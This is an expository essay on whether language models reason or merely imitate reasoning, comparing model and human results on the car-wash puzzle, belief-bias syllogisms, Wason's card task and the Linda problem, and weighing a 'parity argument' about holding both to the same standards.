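# Judging Reasoning in Humans and AI Models by the Same Standards

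## What is claimed when a model is said only to imitate reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Such models now solve problems in mathematics, logic and everyday planning that people solve by reasoning. Many critics accept these results but argue that a model's correct answers come from reproducing patterns in its training text, not from reasoning. Much of the evidence for this imitation claim comes from tests that models fail, and people fail some of the same tests.

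A one-line puzzle that spread on social media in February 2026 illustrates the difficulty. It asks whether someone who wants a clean car and lives 50 metres from a car wash should walk or drive there. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a post in which all four chat assistants recommended walking. One user, quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, concluded, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test." Wunderlich then tested 53 models for the software company Opper, reporting the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On a single try, 42 of the models chose walking. Over ten tries each, five models chose driving every time and 33 never did.

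The usual reply was that people would fail too, so the survey firm Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two-way choice. Driving was chosen by 71.5% of them, a better result than 46 of the 53 models achieved. The other 2,850 or so made the error that sceptics had taken as proof against the models, yet nobody supposes that these people cannot reason. They had to choose between two buttons with, in Wunderlich's words, "no time to think".

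Models can also have more or less time to think, in a sense. Researchers have known since 2022 that a model solves more problems if it first writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering; OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model produces a chain and an answer, an external checker grades the answer, and training makes text that ends in right answers more likely. Training typically doesn't reward the chain itself for being correct. Chris Hay of IBM attributed the car-wash failures mostly to small models and to models with this "thinking" switched off. Marina Danilevsky, also of IBM, added that models have since learned the example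 from the internet, so a correct answer today also proves little.

Murray Shanahan made an early version of the imitation claim in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), where he argued that a well-prompted model that appears to reason correctly does so by mimicking well-formed arguments in its training text or its prompt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it, and he repeats the argument in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He likens the chain of thought to mumbling words to jog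 one's memory. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares the model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can match a new problem to them as long as the format stays the same.

The claim that a model only imitates reasoning doesn't require it to have a giant table of stored answers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set that version aside because models produce text that their training data does not contain and can memorise only so much. The remaining version is that models interpolate, succeeding on problems close to their training examples and failing on distant ones. This version makes predictions, but Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, complains that the charge of "mere mimicry" often makes none, because critics reclassify each new success as better mimicry. A critic can answer him by naming, in advance, a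 test that a reasoner would pass and an imitator would fail.

Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept that models imitate reasoning but deny that they only imitate it. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, they argue that a model that imitates thinking out loud, tests the paths it has written and revises them is performing a form of reasoning, though a brittle one. Depending on what "reasoning" means, they disagree with Kambhampati either about what the models do or about what to call it.

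### Three meanings of genuine reasoning

On the least demanding view, reasoning is reliable correct inference. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defines it as breaking down a complex problem, applying logical rules and arriving at a correct conclusion. On this view, a good enough record on varied problems would show that a system reasons, however it acquired the ability.

Other writers care about the process. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the core of inference is the "bare inferential transition", a step between representations with a sentence-like structure, guided by rules built into the system's architecture. The rules must be logical and work the same way whatever the content. For example, a system can move from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" whether P is about rain or tax law. Completing "curiosity killed the" with "cat" is different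 because it depends on those particular words. Millière and Buckner report mixed evidence on whether models work this way. A small network trained on symbolic programs learned to trace chains of variable assignments regardless of which variables appeared. Language models can also form a content-independent mechanism for syllogisms, but stored knowledge about the world can override it.

The most demanding view adds that the reasoner must understand or endorse the step. Under the philosopher Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition", a person who infers something takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. If models have no beliefs, they fail this condition however well they score on tests. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, objects that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the inferential knowledge that people ordinarily credit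 themselves with. A critic who relies on the condition can also make little use of test scores or arguments from error, because a person who reasons poorly may still take bad premises to support a bad conclusion. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) notes that Boghossian's account is meant to capture how we can be responsible for reasoning poorly.

The car-wash question shows how the three views differ. A model that reliably answers "drive" to such questions satisfies the reliability view. The process view also requires the answer to depend on the fact that the car has to be at the car wash, and the endorsement view requires the model to accept that fact as its reason. In Wunderlich's single run, two models from the company Perplexity chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. In the ten-run test, one of them gave the same argument each time and concluded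 "walk".

### Performance and competence

Perplexity's lucky answer illustrates the distinction between performance and competence, which psychologists and linguists have used since the 1960s. Performance is how well a system does on a given test under given conditions, and competence is the capacity the test is meant to reveal. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, explain the difference with one student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails because of anxiety. The student's anxiety is an auxiliary factor, meaning that it lowers performance but is not part of the capacity being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length and output limits among the possible auxiliary factors for models.

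Li and colleagues tested whether a model's correct answers came from reasoning about the problem. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes a hidden constraint, for instance by changing the object someone must move from a couch to a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, chose correctly every time the constraint applied. With the constraint gone, it still chose the cautious option in 18% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. Some of its perfect score therefore came from a habit of caution. The human figure somewhat understates how often people make this mistake, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

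In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions that invite calculation about an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. Yet when the researchers asked about the relevant fact separately from the task, models that had failed could often supply it. The researchers call this a failure of "elicitation, not competence". That is fair if competence means knowing that slotted spoons leak, but if it means using that fact unprompted, the models lacked some of it. The failure rates also need careful interpretation because the researchers kept questions that a model had already got wrong.

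Psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance both to explain away people's successes and to excuse their failures. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers on language models use it almost entirely to explain away successes. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls a related habit "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* defines as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated conception of human competence. The habit can be corrected in two ways. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that it may be reasonable to discount some of the models' slips as we discount our own, or else that human errors under matched conditions ought to count as well.

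### The criteria critics use

Five criteria recur in arguments for the imitation claim.

- Insensitivity to content. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a true reasoning system would not care about the names in a mathematical problem, because the logic stays the same. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024), whose subtitle declares models "not yet genuine reasoners", draws on the Linda problem, which asks whether an outspoken philosophy graduate is more probably a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second cannot be more probable, and the paper itself reports that people tend to choose it.
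- Stability under small changes. A reasoner who can solve a problem should solve it again with different numbers or an irrelevant extra sentence. GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered school arithmetic problems, is the best-known test of this.
- Success on long problems. Someone who has grasped a method should be able to keep applying it, and a study by Apple researchers found that reasoning models collapse on puzzles with many moves.
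- Truthful self-explanation. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the prompt and the chain of thought lead to the answer in any logically interpretable way, and find that they often do not. They add that people's after-the-fact explanations may shed little light on their own thinking.
- A human-like process. Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's strategy lacks generality because it differs from ours, and reply that a model with its own general method of addition can still add. Not every critic relies on this criterion; Kambhampati and colleagues expressly disclaim it.

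The first three are measures of performance that critics read as signs of the underlying process. That reading is where human results become relevant.

### The parity argument

Millière and Buckner describe a common reply when someone points to a model's errors, which is that people make similar errors and we still count them as reasoners. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make the same parity argument in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, where they call for "consistent goalposts".

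1. Suppose, with the critic, that whatever fails criterion C does not reason.
2. People fail C when researchers test and score them in the same way.
3. People reason.
4. So some reasoners fail C, and the supposition in step 1 is false.
5. So a model's failure on C does not show that the model does not reason.

The argument is valid, because people serve as a counterexample to a general rule. A critic has three ways out.

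The easiest response is to drop the criterion and raise a different objection. Marcus comes close to doing this when he discusses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. He concedes that many people fail with eight discs, then says that he wants machines to overcome human weaknesses, as calculators do. That is a sensible thing to want, but it is not an argument that the machine does not reason.

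A critic can instead deny that people reason in the cases where they fail. Perhaps those who chose walking never reasoned about the car and merely reacted to "50 metres". This is plausible, and it fits Millière and Buckner's account, in which human thought mixes rule-based steps with associations that sometimes interfere. But then reasoning is something a system does on some occasions and not on others, so a model's failure would show only that it did not reason that time.

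The remaining reply to the parity argument is that people and models fail for different reasons. Marcus says that people often fail long puzzles for lack of memory, and that a machine with gigabytes of it has no such excuse. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author of the Apple puzzle study, told him that the researchers had never argued that humans have no limits. They had given models the solution method to follow, and it did not help. This reply seems the strongest of the three, but it is also the hardest to support, because it needs evidence about why both people and models fail. Li and colleagues supply some for models. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and found that the preference for walking fell along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, shifted by a roughly constant amount. If the need for the car had determined the choice, distance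 would have made no difference. To use this result against the parity argument, a critic would have to show that the people who chose walking do not follow a similar curve.

Step 1 is also stricter than most critics intend. They usually mean that failure is evidence against reasoning, and human errors only weaken that evidence. If an imitator always answered "walk" and reasoners never did, one wrong answer would show that the answerer was an imitator. If reasoners answer "walk" 28.5% of the time, a wrong answer is only about three and a half times as likely to come from an imitator as from a reasoner. If every person has the same 28.5% chance of error on each try, ten wrong answers in ten tries would be far stronger evidence. But if the same quarter or so of people would choose walking every time, repetition adds almost nothing, and we can't tell from Rapidata's single percentage which is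 the case.

Even when the parity argument succeeds completely, it only removes an objection. Hussain and colleagues say that they make no positive case for cognition in models. A coin toss would get the car-wash question wrong about half the time, and people's errors on the same question don't show that the coin thinks. Evidence that a model reasons has to come from elsewhere, such as successes that a shortcut could not produce or direct study of the mechanism behind those successes.

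## How does the content of an argument mislead human reasoners?

Critics who expect a reasoner to ignore content are asking for something that psychologists have tested in people since the 1920s. The usual material is the syllogism, an argument in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories. Here is an example:

- No cigarettes are cheap.
- Some addictive things are cheap.
- So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

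An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. In this one, the second premise guarantees that at least one cheap addictive thing exists, and the first premise means that thing can't be a cigarette. The conclusion therefore follows, whether or not cigarettes are actually cheap.

If we exchange "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises but keep the conclusion, the argument becomes: no addictive things are cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is as believable as before, but it no longer follows. If some cigarettes were cheap and the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

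Many people still accept this argument. A content effect is a change in reasoning accuracy caused by changing what a problem is about while keeping its logical form the same. Belief bias is the content effect in which people judge an argument valid because they find its conclusion believable.

### Measuring belief bias

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) introduced the method that became standard. A rival theory held that people reason well but misread the premises, for instance by taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are A. The researchers therefore used only premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some A are B", which mean the same when reversed.

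In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic each read four passages of about 80 words in the style of a news article. The premises appeared among other sentences about police dogs, foreign aid, smoking or wealth. The students had to treat everything in the passage as true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Each student judged one conclusion that was valid and believable, one that was valid and unbelievable, one that was invalid and believable, and one that was invalid and unbelievable. A separate group of 32 people had rated how believable the conclusions were.

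The table shows the percentage of conclusions that students accepted in this experiment and two follow-ups. The bottom row averages the three experiments, weighted by number of participants, and gives the figures usually quoted for the study.

| Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Belief-bias gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
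| Experiment 1 (24) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 | 65 |
| Experiment 2 (64) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 | 38.5 |
| Experiment 3 (32) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 | 49.5 |
| All (120) | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 | 47 |

The belief-bias gap in the last column is accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree, minus accuracy on arguments where they conflict. Accuracy is the acceptance rate for valid arguments and the rejection rate for invalid ones.

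- Logic and belief agree when the argument is valid and believable (89% correct) or invalid and unbelievable (100 − 10 = 90% correct). The average is 89.5%.
- Logic and belief conflict when the argument is valid but unbelievable (56% correct) or invalid but believable (100 − 71 = 29% correct). The average is 42.5%.
- The gap is 89.5 − 42.5 = 47 percentage points.

If VB, VU, IB and IU stand for the four acceptance rates in the order of the table, the same sum simplifies to:

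gap = ½ [(VB − VU) + (IB − IU)]

In this form, the gap is the average amount by which a believable conclusion raises acceptance. Acceptance rose by 33 points for valid arguments and 61 for invalid ones. Someone who judged only by believability would have a gap of 100 points. A perfect logician and someone who tossed a coin would both have a gap of zero, so the gap means little without overall accuracy. Accuracy here was 66%, compared with the 50% expected from coin-tossing.

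The students also responded to logic, though belief influenced them more. Validity raised acceptance by 18 points when the conclusion was believable and by 46 when it was not, an average of 32.

Evans and colleagues then tried to eliminate the bias. In the second experiment, one group received the premises without the news article, and other groups thought aloud, explained their answers afterwards or said nothing. The bias appeared in every group. In the third experiment, the instructions told students to answer yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed logically, and repeated this at the end. The gap was still about 50 points. In the 2003 review *In two minds*, Evans concludes that strong instructions reduce belief bias without eliminating it. In one experiment in *Debiasing by instruction*, the bias persisted even with the added emphasis on logical necessity. Robison and Unsworth (2016),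 in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, studied 157 people and again found lower accuracy and slower answers when logic and belief conflicted.

The Plymouth students' remarks while thinking aloud give some idea of how the errors arose. In about a quarter of cases, a student mentioned a premise before the conclusion. In these cases, students rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions only 30% of the time, compared with 70% when they mentioned the conclusion alone. Working from the premises helped much less with invalid arguments that had believable conclusions, which students still accepted 54% of the time. Evans and colleagues took the remarks to be partly a record of reasoning and partly rationalisation.

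The third experiment also gives some evidence on whether the same people always make the mistake, which Rapidata's single percentage for the car-wash question couldn't show. Each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other; of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. With only 32 students this is a rough result, but it looks more like each person resolving a conflict differently from one occasion to the next than like a split between people who can reason and people who can't.

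### The four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a different test in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must pick the cards they would need to turn over to check the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

- The A card needs turning. Any number other than 3 on the back would make the rule false.
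- The D card doesn't. The rule concerns only cards with an A, so any number may go with a D.
- The 3 card doesn't. An A on the back would fit the rule, but so would any other letter, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 3.
- The 7 card needs turning. An A on the back would make the rule false.

Most people choose A and 3, or A alone. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites early experiments in which 46% of participants chose A and 3, 33% chose A alone and 4% chose the correct pair. Evans puts the usual success rate at 10 to 20%.

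*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 104 experiments with abstract rules like this one and put the share of people who chose the correct pair at 19%. That figure is somewhat too high, because it leaves out everyone who chose something other than the four most common combinations. In one experiment the paper describes, 20 of 351 participants chose the correct pair, which is 9% of those who chose one of the four combinations but only 6% of all participants.

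The psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox published a much easier version in 1982. Participants imagined being police officers in a bar, checking that anyone drinking beer was above a certain age. The cards stood for four customers, one drinking beer, one drinking Coke, one aged 22 and one aged 16. According to Evans, about 75% correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to the A and 7 cards.

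Everyday content by itself brings a modest improvement, although people often cite this result as evidence that familiar content makes logic easy. Griggs and Cox also tried rules about travel and postage, which had helped participants in earlier studies, but Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that these did not help their American participants. Ragni and colleagues found that, among the four most common choices, the correct one made up 29% for everyday rules and 64% for rules about what people may or must do.

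The drinking-age version also changes the question. Participants given the letters and numbers must work out whether a rule is true, while those given the bar scenario take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. The jump from under 20% to 75% therefore reflects both the change in content and the change in task. Anyone who uses it as a benchmark for a model should give the model both versions with the same instructions people had.

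### Linda and the meaning of "probable"

In the Linda problem, "feminist bank teller" can't be more probable than "bank teller", because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. About 85% of people still choose it in the original version by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, reports that the figure falls to 20% or less when the question asks for frequencies, such as how many women out of 100 like Linda belong to each group.

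Gigerenzer doubts that most of the 85% made an error. "Probable" can mean plausible in ordinary English, and the description of Linda makes the feminist bank teller the more plausible character. In the studies he reviews, some 20 to 50% of participants seem to have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. On that reading the two options don't overlap, and the feminist bank teller may well be more likely. He thinks Kahneman and Tversky chose a rule of probability first and then added the story, whereas a practising statistician would start with the story. He also considers it contentious to apply probability theory to a single event, such as whether Linda is a bank teller. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* clarifies that he doesn't deny that such judgements have standards, but objects that Kahneman and Tversky assumed theirs without arguing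 for them.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that judgements of frequency show large, systematic biases too. They also pointed to a dice game in which participants placed bets, so they did not have to interpret the word "probable". Many still preferred the less likely combination. Gigerenzer answered that asking for frequencies largely removes the error in the dice game as well.

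The dice game shows that the ambiguity of "probable" can't fully explain the errors. But rewording the problem cuts errors from 85% to 20%, so much of the failure came from the wording, an auxiliary factor. The original figure is therefore a poor measure of whether people can grasp the relation between a group and a smaller group inside it. If a model fails the original Linda problem, researchers should also test it on the frequency version before drawing a conclusion about its competence.

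### Are these errors of reasoning?

Results like these started a long argument about whether people are rational. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show that people are irrational. He held that our standards of good reasoning rest on what ordinary people find right when they think about it. An account of human reasoning competence rests on the same intuitions, so the competence can't fall short of the standards. In his view, the errors people make in experiments must be faults of performance, such as lapses of attention or limits of memory.

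Kahneman joked that defenders of this kind recognise only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists." He had a point, because a defence that can excuse any error doesn't depend on the evidence. Momentary lapses also explain the Plymouth results badly. They should be about as common whether or not a conclusion is believable, but students wrongly accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

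If Cohen's argument worked, a critic of language models would have a principled reason to hold models and people to different standards. Human intuitions would set the standard for reasoning, so human errors could never count against human competence, while a model's errors could still count against its competence. But "people reason competently" would then be true by definition, so a critic who defends people this way can't also cite test results as the reason for treating models differently.

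Oaksford and Chater offered a defence that yields predictions. They suggest that people treat the card task like an everyday question, trying to learn as much as possible from each enquiry. In their example, someone testing whether eating tripe makes people sick could ask a tripe eater, a tripe avoider, a sick person or a well person. These correspond to the A, D, 3 and 7 cards respectively.

They compare the hypothesis that everyone who eats tripe feels sick with the alternative that tripe and sickness are unrelated. Uncertainty about which is true, measured in bits, is −Σ P(H) log₂ P(H), where P(H) is the probability of each hypothesis and Σ sums over both. If the hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The value of an enquiry is how much it is expected to reduce this uncertainty.

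Suppose that one person in ten eats tripe, and that one in ten of the others feels sick anyway. A tripe eater is certain to be sick if the hypothesis is true, and has a one in ten chance of being sick if tripe and sickness are unrelated. With even prior odds, there is a 55% chance that the tripe eater is sick, which moves the odds to ten to one in favour of the hypothesis and leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. There is a 45% chance that the tripe eater is well, which refutes the hypothesis and leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44, or about 0.24 bits, so asking a tripe eater whether they feel sick provides about 0.76 bits of information. The same calculation gives 0.16 bits for asking a sick person whether they ate tripe, 0.05 for asking a well person and nothing for asking a tripe avoider whether they feel sick.

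The cards' order of value is A, 3, 7, D, and people's choices follow it. In the experiment with 351 participants, 69% turned the card corresponding to A, 49% the 3, 26% the 7 and 19% the D, so the common "mistake" of turning the 3 looks like a sensible habit.

However, the result depends on tripe eating and sickness being rare. If half of all people ate tripe and half of the others felt sick, asking a well person would give about 0.31 bits and asking a sick person only 0.02, so the 7 would be a much better choice than the 3. Oaksford and Chater argue that rarity is normal in everyday life, but it isn't always true of the cards. Some versions use a rule about vowels and even numbers, and half of all whole numbers are even. The task also often concerns only the four cards on the table, and turning the 3 can't show whether the rule is true of them. So people may be applying a good everyday strategy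 to a question that needs a different one, which excuses the error but doesn't make the answer correct.

Psychologists haven't settled on this explanation either. Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories of the card task and call that number "embarrassing for cognitive science". They set aside Oaksford and Chater's theory because it doesn't predict how many people will choose each combination of cards, and favour one that Johnson-Laird and Wason proposed in 1970. *Optimal data selection* defends a revised version of the information account. *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) reproduces a critique which objects that the favoured theory often fails to fit the data. This dispute matters to a critic who says that people and models fail the same test for different reasons, because nobody has established why people fail this one.

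### The people who answer correctly

While most of this debate concerned the answer most people give, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied who gives the standard correct answer. Evans reports that these people tend to score higher on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The difference in scores was much larger on the abstract card task than on a realistic version. Among the students they studied, SAT scores correlated at 0.39 with success on the abstract cards and at 0.41 to 0.47 with success on syllogisms where logic and belief conflict.

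These correlations are evidence against the view that psychologists marked the answers by the wrong standard. If A and 7 were not the right cards, we would not expect the students who are best at other intellectual tasks to choose them more often. Stanovich and West also found that people who did badly on one reasoning task tended to do badly on others, which random lapses would not easily explain. The Plymouth students' inconsistency is compatible with this finding, because some people can be more prone to an error than others without making it every time.

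But a correlation of 0.47 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in scores. Evans also cautions that high scorers stand out for abstract reasoning and the ability to follow instructions, not for logic as such. Students may do well on admissions tests partly because they are good at working out which reading of a question the examiner intended. Training on exam-like questions could give a language model the same advantage.

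### Why psychologists still regarded people as reasoners

Even the psychologists most struck by these errors rarely concluded that people don't reason. Evans and colleagues complained that readers mistook their view for an attack on "man's proven intelligence", when they meant to explain differently how that intelligence works. Evans later described reasoning as a competition between two systems. One is fast, automatic and draws on prior knowledge, while the other is slow, limited by working memory and capable of abstract reasoning. He cites a brain-imaging study by Vinod Goel and Raymond Dolan that used problems where logic and belief conflict. Correct answers were associated with activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex, and answers based on belief with activity in another. This supports the idea that different processes produce the two kinds of answer, although the location of brain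 activity doesn't show that either process is logical.

The Plymouth students' answers are the best evidence that they reasoned. Someone who judged only by belief would accept unbelievable conclusions equally often whether or not they were valid. The students accepted 56% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones. The difference remained when Evans and colleagues removed a superficial cue, the position of the word "some". This argument doesn't depend on who or what is answering, so it would apply equally to a model that produced the same pattern under the same controls.

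Success on the drinking-age problem is weaker evidence of logical reasoning. Evans thinks that knowledge about bars and under-age drinkers strongly cues the right answer, so people need little abstract logic to find it. If a model solved this problem but failed the letter problem, a critic would say it was reproducing familiar patterns. If that inference is fair, it also applies to people with the same results, at least on the drinking-age problem.

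Oaksford and Chater's defence has a different limitation. They follow the psychologist John Anderson in calling behaviour rational if it is well adapted to its environment, even if logical rules play no part in producing it. Their defence would satisfy someone who thinks of reasoning as reliable success, but not someone who thinks reasoning requires a particular kind of process.

Much of the confidence that people reason comes from outside these experiments. People plan journeys, argue in court and prove theorems, and a wrong choice among four cards can't outweigh all of that. This is a good reason to accept step 3 of the parity argument, the premise that people reason. Supporters of models can also point to a record of solved problems, but a critic who makes the imitation claim will not accept it on the same terms, because they dispute how the models solved those problems.

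## Do models make the same content errors as people?

Believable content misleads both language models and people. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. Their first preprint covered only models. They added human participants in 2023, and the 2024 version compares 985 people in the UK with five models on the same newly written problems.

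There were three tasks:

- Simple inference. Participants completed a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The first is true, but the second is what follows.
- Syllogisms. Participants judged whether an argument was valid.
- Wason's four cards. Some rules were realistic, such as one requiring passengers who leave the US to have shown a passport. Others were arbitrary, such as one linking plural words to positive emotions. Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so a guess would succeed one time in six.

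The models were Google's Chinchilla, Flan-PaLM 2 and two sizes of PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. None could write out reasoning. The researchers counted the permitted answer to which a model gave the highest probability, usually after correcting for answers that were likely whatever the question.

On simple inferences, people and models were mostly right, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all five models did better when a conclusion's validity matched its believability. For people, GPT-3.5 and the two larger Google models, validity also affected answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable, as it had for the Plymouth students. The answers from Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 depended largely on believability.

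On the card task, people as a whole did no better than guessing, and a 50p bonus for the right answer made no significant difference. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than guessing only on realistic rules. The models generally did better than people. Realistic rules clearly helped three of the five models, and the effect was borderline for the other two.

Even among syllogisms of the same type, such as valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, models tended to get the same problems wrong that people often did. The simple inferences showed the same pattern, and both correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.001). On both tasks, models also tended to be less confident about problems that people took longer to answer.

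This is close to the evidence required for the second step of the parity argument. People and models worked under nearly the same conditions, although people could change their choice of cards before continuing and models could not. If sensitivity to content shows that these models don't reason, it also shows that the people who took part don't reason.

All five models are now old, however. They date from 2022 and 2023, before the first reasoning models.

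### Belief bias in newer models

Some newer models still show a large effect when they have to answer immediately. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models on syllogisms covering all 64 possible pairs of premises. They measured the belief-bias gap with the same formula as in the previous section, so the table below compares two of their models with the Plymouth students. The first four columns of numbers show the percentage of conclusions accepted.

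| Who answered | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plymouth students | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 97 | 61 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 95 | 93 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

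Writing out the steps removed most of the gap in both models, whereas the Plymouth students still showed a gap when they thought aloud. The table also shows that different errors can produce a gap. The students' most common mistake was to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Qwen3-14B rarely made this mistake, even when it answered directly. Its gap came mainly from rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which it did almost as often as the students.

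In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) compared 14 models available in late 2025 on 160 syllogisms. Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, at 46.9 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gap of 1.4 points and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a gap of 0.8. Gemini and GPT-OSS were right more than 98% of the time when logic and belief conflicted, compared with 42.5% for the Plymouth students.

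Llama's 46.9 looks like a close match to the human 47, but the two numbers measure different things. Half of the 160 syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. The published totals imply that the set contained:

- 18 valid arguments with believable conclusions and 64 invalid ones with "unbelievable" conclusions, where logic and belief agree
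- 58 valid arguments with "unbelievable" conclusions and 20 invalid ones with believable conclusions, where they conflict

A model that answered "invalid" every time would get 64 of the first 82 right (78%) and 20 of the other 78 (26%), a gap of 52 points without any influence from belief. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of valid arguments and about 2% of invalid ones. At those rates, its gap would have been about 43 points even if believability made no difference. The uneven split of valid and invalid arguments between the two groups also helps explain why two models that accepted arguments too readily had negative gaps. It can't explain the results of the best models, which made almost no errors.

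The comparison with people is loose for other reasons too. The Plymouth students had to find the premises in a news article. Poddar and colleagues stated the premises plainly, told the models that they were experts in syllogistic reasoning, and in most settings took a majority vote over five to ten tries. There is also no agreed way to match a student's time with the length of a model's chain of thought. But these differences are very unlikely to explain the difference between 98% and 42.5%, especially since the students' gap was still about 50 points even with strong instructions.

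Newer models also do better on the card task when the rule concerns a duty. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) compared duties, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved every problem about duties and 70% of the arbitrary ones. Qwen3-32B solved 99% and 60%. Both did far better on arbitrary rules than people usually do, but like people, they did better still on duties. The advantage for duties may be specific to this task. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning about what people must or may do with reasoning about what must or might be true, and models did better with duties on some tasks and worse on others.

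The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these. Given the trend, they are unlikely to show a large belief-bias gap on plain syllogisms.

### The SemEval-2026 score

Task 11 of SemEval-2026, a competition for language-processing systems, asked entrants to judge syllogisms without being swayed by their content. The organisers ranked systems by a score that combines accuracy with the content effect, both on a scale from 0 to 100:

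score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) report an accuracy of 95.29 and a content effect of 3.21 for their own entry. The score is accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so their entry scores 95.29 / 2.44, or about 39. With the same accuracy and no content effect, it would have scored 95.29.

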